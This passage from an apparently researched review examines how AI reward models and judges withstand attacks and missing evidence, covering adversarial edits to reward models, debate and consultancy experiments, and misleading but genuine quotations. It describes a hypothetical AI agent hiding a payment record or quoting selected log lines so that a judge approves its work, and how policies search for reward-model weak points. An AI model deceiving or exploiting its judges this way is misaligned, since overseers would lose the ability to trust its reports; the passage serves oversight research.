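Training on simple edits gave some protection against guided swaps, and training on guided swaps gave some protection against simple edits. Neither gave much protection against inserted sentences. The split between editing and insertion attacks was sharper among rerankers, where training on inserted sentences cut the success of that attack from 21.1% to 0.2% but made all three editing attacks slightly more successful. Training rerankers on simple edits raised the success of insertions to 23.0%.

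Paraphrase training, which had helped on reWordBench, did very little here. It raised the average number of rounds that simple edits needed from 98 to 128, while the combined training raised it to 276. Paraphrase training probably helped less here because Wu and colleagues designed their changes without reference to any particular model, whereas these attacks search for weak points in the model they target. A policy in training also searches for weak points, so these attacks are probably closer to what a reward model has to withstand in use.

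The team also trained 8-billion-parameter policies with these reward models. Google's Gemini 3 Flash rated answers from the policies trained with a combined-defence reward model better in about 46% of comparisons and answers from the policies trained with an ordinary one better in 39–43%, with the rest tied. This margin of 4 to 7 points is modest, but it held at both strengths of the defence and both settings of the penalty for drifting from the starting point. The policies trained with the defended reward models also drifted less.

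One training method can evidently work for several kinds of scoring model, but the team did not test whether robustness learned by one model carries over to another. It trained each model separately, from a different base model and on data from its own task, and did not try using a reranker that had learned to resist edited passages to judge AI answers.

### Losing an input that training relied on

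A judge trained on complete records may do worse than a blind judge when a record goes missing, even though it can still read everything else. The evidence for this comes from classifiers. *Do More Modalities Always Help?* (Sui, Tan and colleagues, October 2026) compares models trained on text and images with models trained on text alone, across nine designs and three datasets. In 26 of the 27 combinations, models that had both text and images in training and testing did best, text-only models came next, and models trained on both but tested without images did worst.

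Without the image, the models trained on both text and images scored an average of 4.7 F1 points lower on a 100-point scale, and as much as 20.3 points lower. Some of that drop comes from the lost information, but the text-only specialists usually did better with no more information.

Li and colleagues found the same pattern in image reward models. When tested without images, models trained with images scored 0.7 to 2.9 points lower than models trained without them. A judge trained on complete payment records may therefore do worse on a blank record than a judge trained without records.

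Training on inputs with missing parts helps. In one comparison, Sui and colleagues trained models on both complete inputs and inputs with no image. For the model with the 20.3-point loss, this recovered 13.6 points and lowered performance on complete inputs by 0.9. Two other designs gained 2.2 and 4.4 points. Their own method, which adjusts one layer of a finished model towards its text-only counterpart, recovered less in all three cases (8.1, 1.4 and 0.01 points) but also lowered performance on complete inputs less.

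The largest of these gains comes from SNLI-VE, where a model must decide whether a picture supports a sentence. Without the picture, the right answer should usually be "cannot tell". A model that still scores well is presumably relying on how people wrote the true and false sentences, the kind of shortcut that hurt the image reward models on unfamiliar data. Similarly, training a judge to be accurate without the payment record could teach it which replies tend to sound honest.

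### Debates about a passage the judge cannot read

The closest text equivalent to image judges that see only selected pixels is a debate about a passage hidden from the judge. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used hard two-answer questions about science-fiction stories, with one answer right and the other wrong. Only the debaters could read the story. Each defended one answer for three rounds, and a program marked quotations as verified if they matched the text. In the one-sided version, called consultancy, a single model defended an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could ask it questions.

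| What the judge received | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | At least 89% (estimate) |

With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, debate closed 62% of the gap between judging without the story and judging with all of it, while consultancy closed 13%. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made it less accurate.

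Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, then widened the comparison to nine tasks. In the three where the judge could not read a source article, every judge except the weakest did better with a debate than when answering alone without the article. But every judge did best when it was given the article. In tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate gave a weaker judge little or no advantage over answering the question alone.

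This pattern suggests that debate helped largely by delivering evidence to the judge. If so, debate could help a developer who cannot show the judge a long record but can give two debaters access to it. The results are less informative about the judge, which still needs someone else to find the decisive lines. Debate would not help with a record that a server has lost, since the debaters would not have it either.

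The main comparisons in both studies also lack a judge given the same amount of text chosen by a neutral search program. With images, averaging over random selections did almost as well as debate. Neutral selection could work well for text too, since Kumar and colleagues' judges lost little recall when they saw only the most relevant sentences.

### Genuine quotations that mislead

Verifying a quotation shows that the words are in the source, but not that they represent it fairly. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) includes a debate about why a family in a story is travelling through space. One debater says they want to colonise planets, and quotes a character who looks forward to a "good-sized community". The other says they want money, and quotes the grandfather's boast about having made a hundred million dollars.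 A judge that has not read the story can hardly tell which quotation matters.

An agent whose payment failed could likewise quote genuine log entries and leave out the error.

Model judges do poorly at resisting this when nobody quotes the other side. In consultancy, a judge that always believed the consultant would be right half the time, and the model judge in Khan and colleagues' experiment did only slightly better, at 54%. When the consultant in Kenton and colleagues' experiment defended the answer it would have picked, judges were about as convinced when that answer was wrong as when it was right. People do better but have a similar weakness. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the errors that human judges made in an earlier consultancy experiment to the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence.

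Debate shifts the job of noticing an omission from the judge to the honest debater. Khan and colleagues read the cases that human judges got wrong. In consultancy, the most common problem was that the judge had failed to get key quotations from a consultant defending the wrong answer. In debate, it was that the honest debater had argued weakly, usually because they chose their quotations badly. The judge may therefore be no better at noticing what is missing. The results also depend on the verification program. Khan and colleagues point out that without it, a dishonest debater could make up a different story.

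Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned the judge on verdicts that people had given in earlier debates and consultancies, because an untrained GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the consultant 72% of the time. They then froze this judge and trained small models to win debates. The judge became 4 percentage points more accurate as the debaters improved, but training consultants to persuade it brought no such gain.

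In a further condition, the judge saw speeches from two consultants, one for each answer and neither aware of the other, which closed most of the gap between consultancy and debate. Hearing evidence for both answers therefore seems to matter more than hearing each side rebut the other. Arnesen and colleagues' judge comes closest in this work to a language model trained on evidence that interested parties selected. But it was trained and tested on debates about stories, so it provides no evidence of transfer from another domain.

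### Debates with nothing hidden

In most of the more recent debate experiments, the debaters have no source that the judge can't see, so the experiments test how well the judge uses arguments, without the added benefit of receiving hidden evidence. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, but fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%, after consultancy.

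Results for model judges varied. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 also fell, from 85.3% to 78.9%, but that could be chance. The paper's title is too sweeping. The researchers had balanced the human groups so that about half began with a false belief about the topic, which left people far more room to improve than GPT-5.2 had. When they gave model judges true or false beliefs through instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%.

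These debates also had no verified quotations, so a judge had to take factual claims on trust or check them against its existing knowledge. We can therefore learn little from Carro and colleagues' results about how a judge handles evidence that one side has and the other hides.

In code and logic puzzles, the judge has something it can check. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the judge saw the whole problem and a proposed solution. A critic could agree or disagree with the solution, and the judge then ruled on whether it was correct. Adding the critic raised F1, averaged over correct and incorrect solutions, by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. A single message from the critic produced nearly all the gain, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

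The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling correct from incorrect output and the judge checked the critic's claims. The smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models often stopped checking. The share of its correct verdicts for which it had done its own verification fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. The judge in Setia and colleagues' experiment likewise investigated less when it had the agent's record as well as its tools. Giving a judge more to read can evidently make it investigate less, which matters if an interested party wrote the extra material.

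The team later added mathematics, where debate beat consultancy in two of three pairings. In one of those two, a judge that saw only the proposed solution did as well as the judge that saw the full debate, so debate appeared to help only because consultancy's one-sided argument made the judge worse. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to tasks without a checkable answer.

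### The missing test

A direct test would compare two reward models or judges that are identical except that one was trained on masked inputs in one domain, such as images. Both would judge cases from another domain in which decisive evidence had been hidden. No published experiment seems to have done this.

The closest evidence comes from the robot-arm reward model of Hwang and colleagues, which did better than the earlier method on both familiar preferences and ones it had not trained on. But the robot's task stayed the same, and the model's input was never missing a number. Neither Zhao and colleagues' training on truncated solutions nor Rubric Dropout hides any evidence from the judge.

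Good results on images can't replace testing the judge directly, partly because the two tasks call for different responses to missing input. A classifier trained on masked photographs learns to keep its answer when part of the picture is hidden. A judge with the same habit would keep approving an AI agent's refunds when the agent hid the payment record, so stronger transfer would make the judge worse. An agent's edited summary also has nothing like the grey square that marks the missing part of a photograph.

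An agent that searched for misleading evidence could exploit a frozen judge trained on random masks, even within a single image dataset. If robustness to random masks does not protect that judge from deliberately selected evidence, there is little reason to expect it to protect a different judge reading text.

The gains might still carry over. Atanasova and colleagues' training on deleted evidence also made most of their fact-checking models better at rejecting evidence written for a different claim, so a model can learn more than how to handle the kinds of deletions it was trained on. But those tests used the same datasets as the training, and no one chose the evidence to fool the model.
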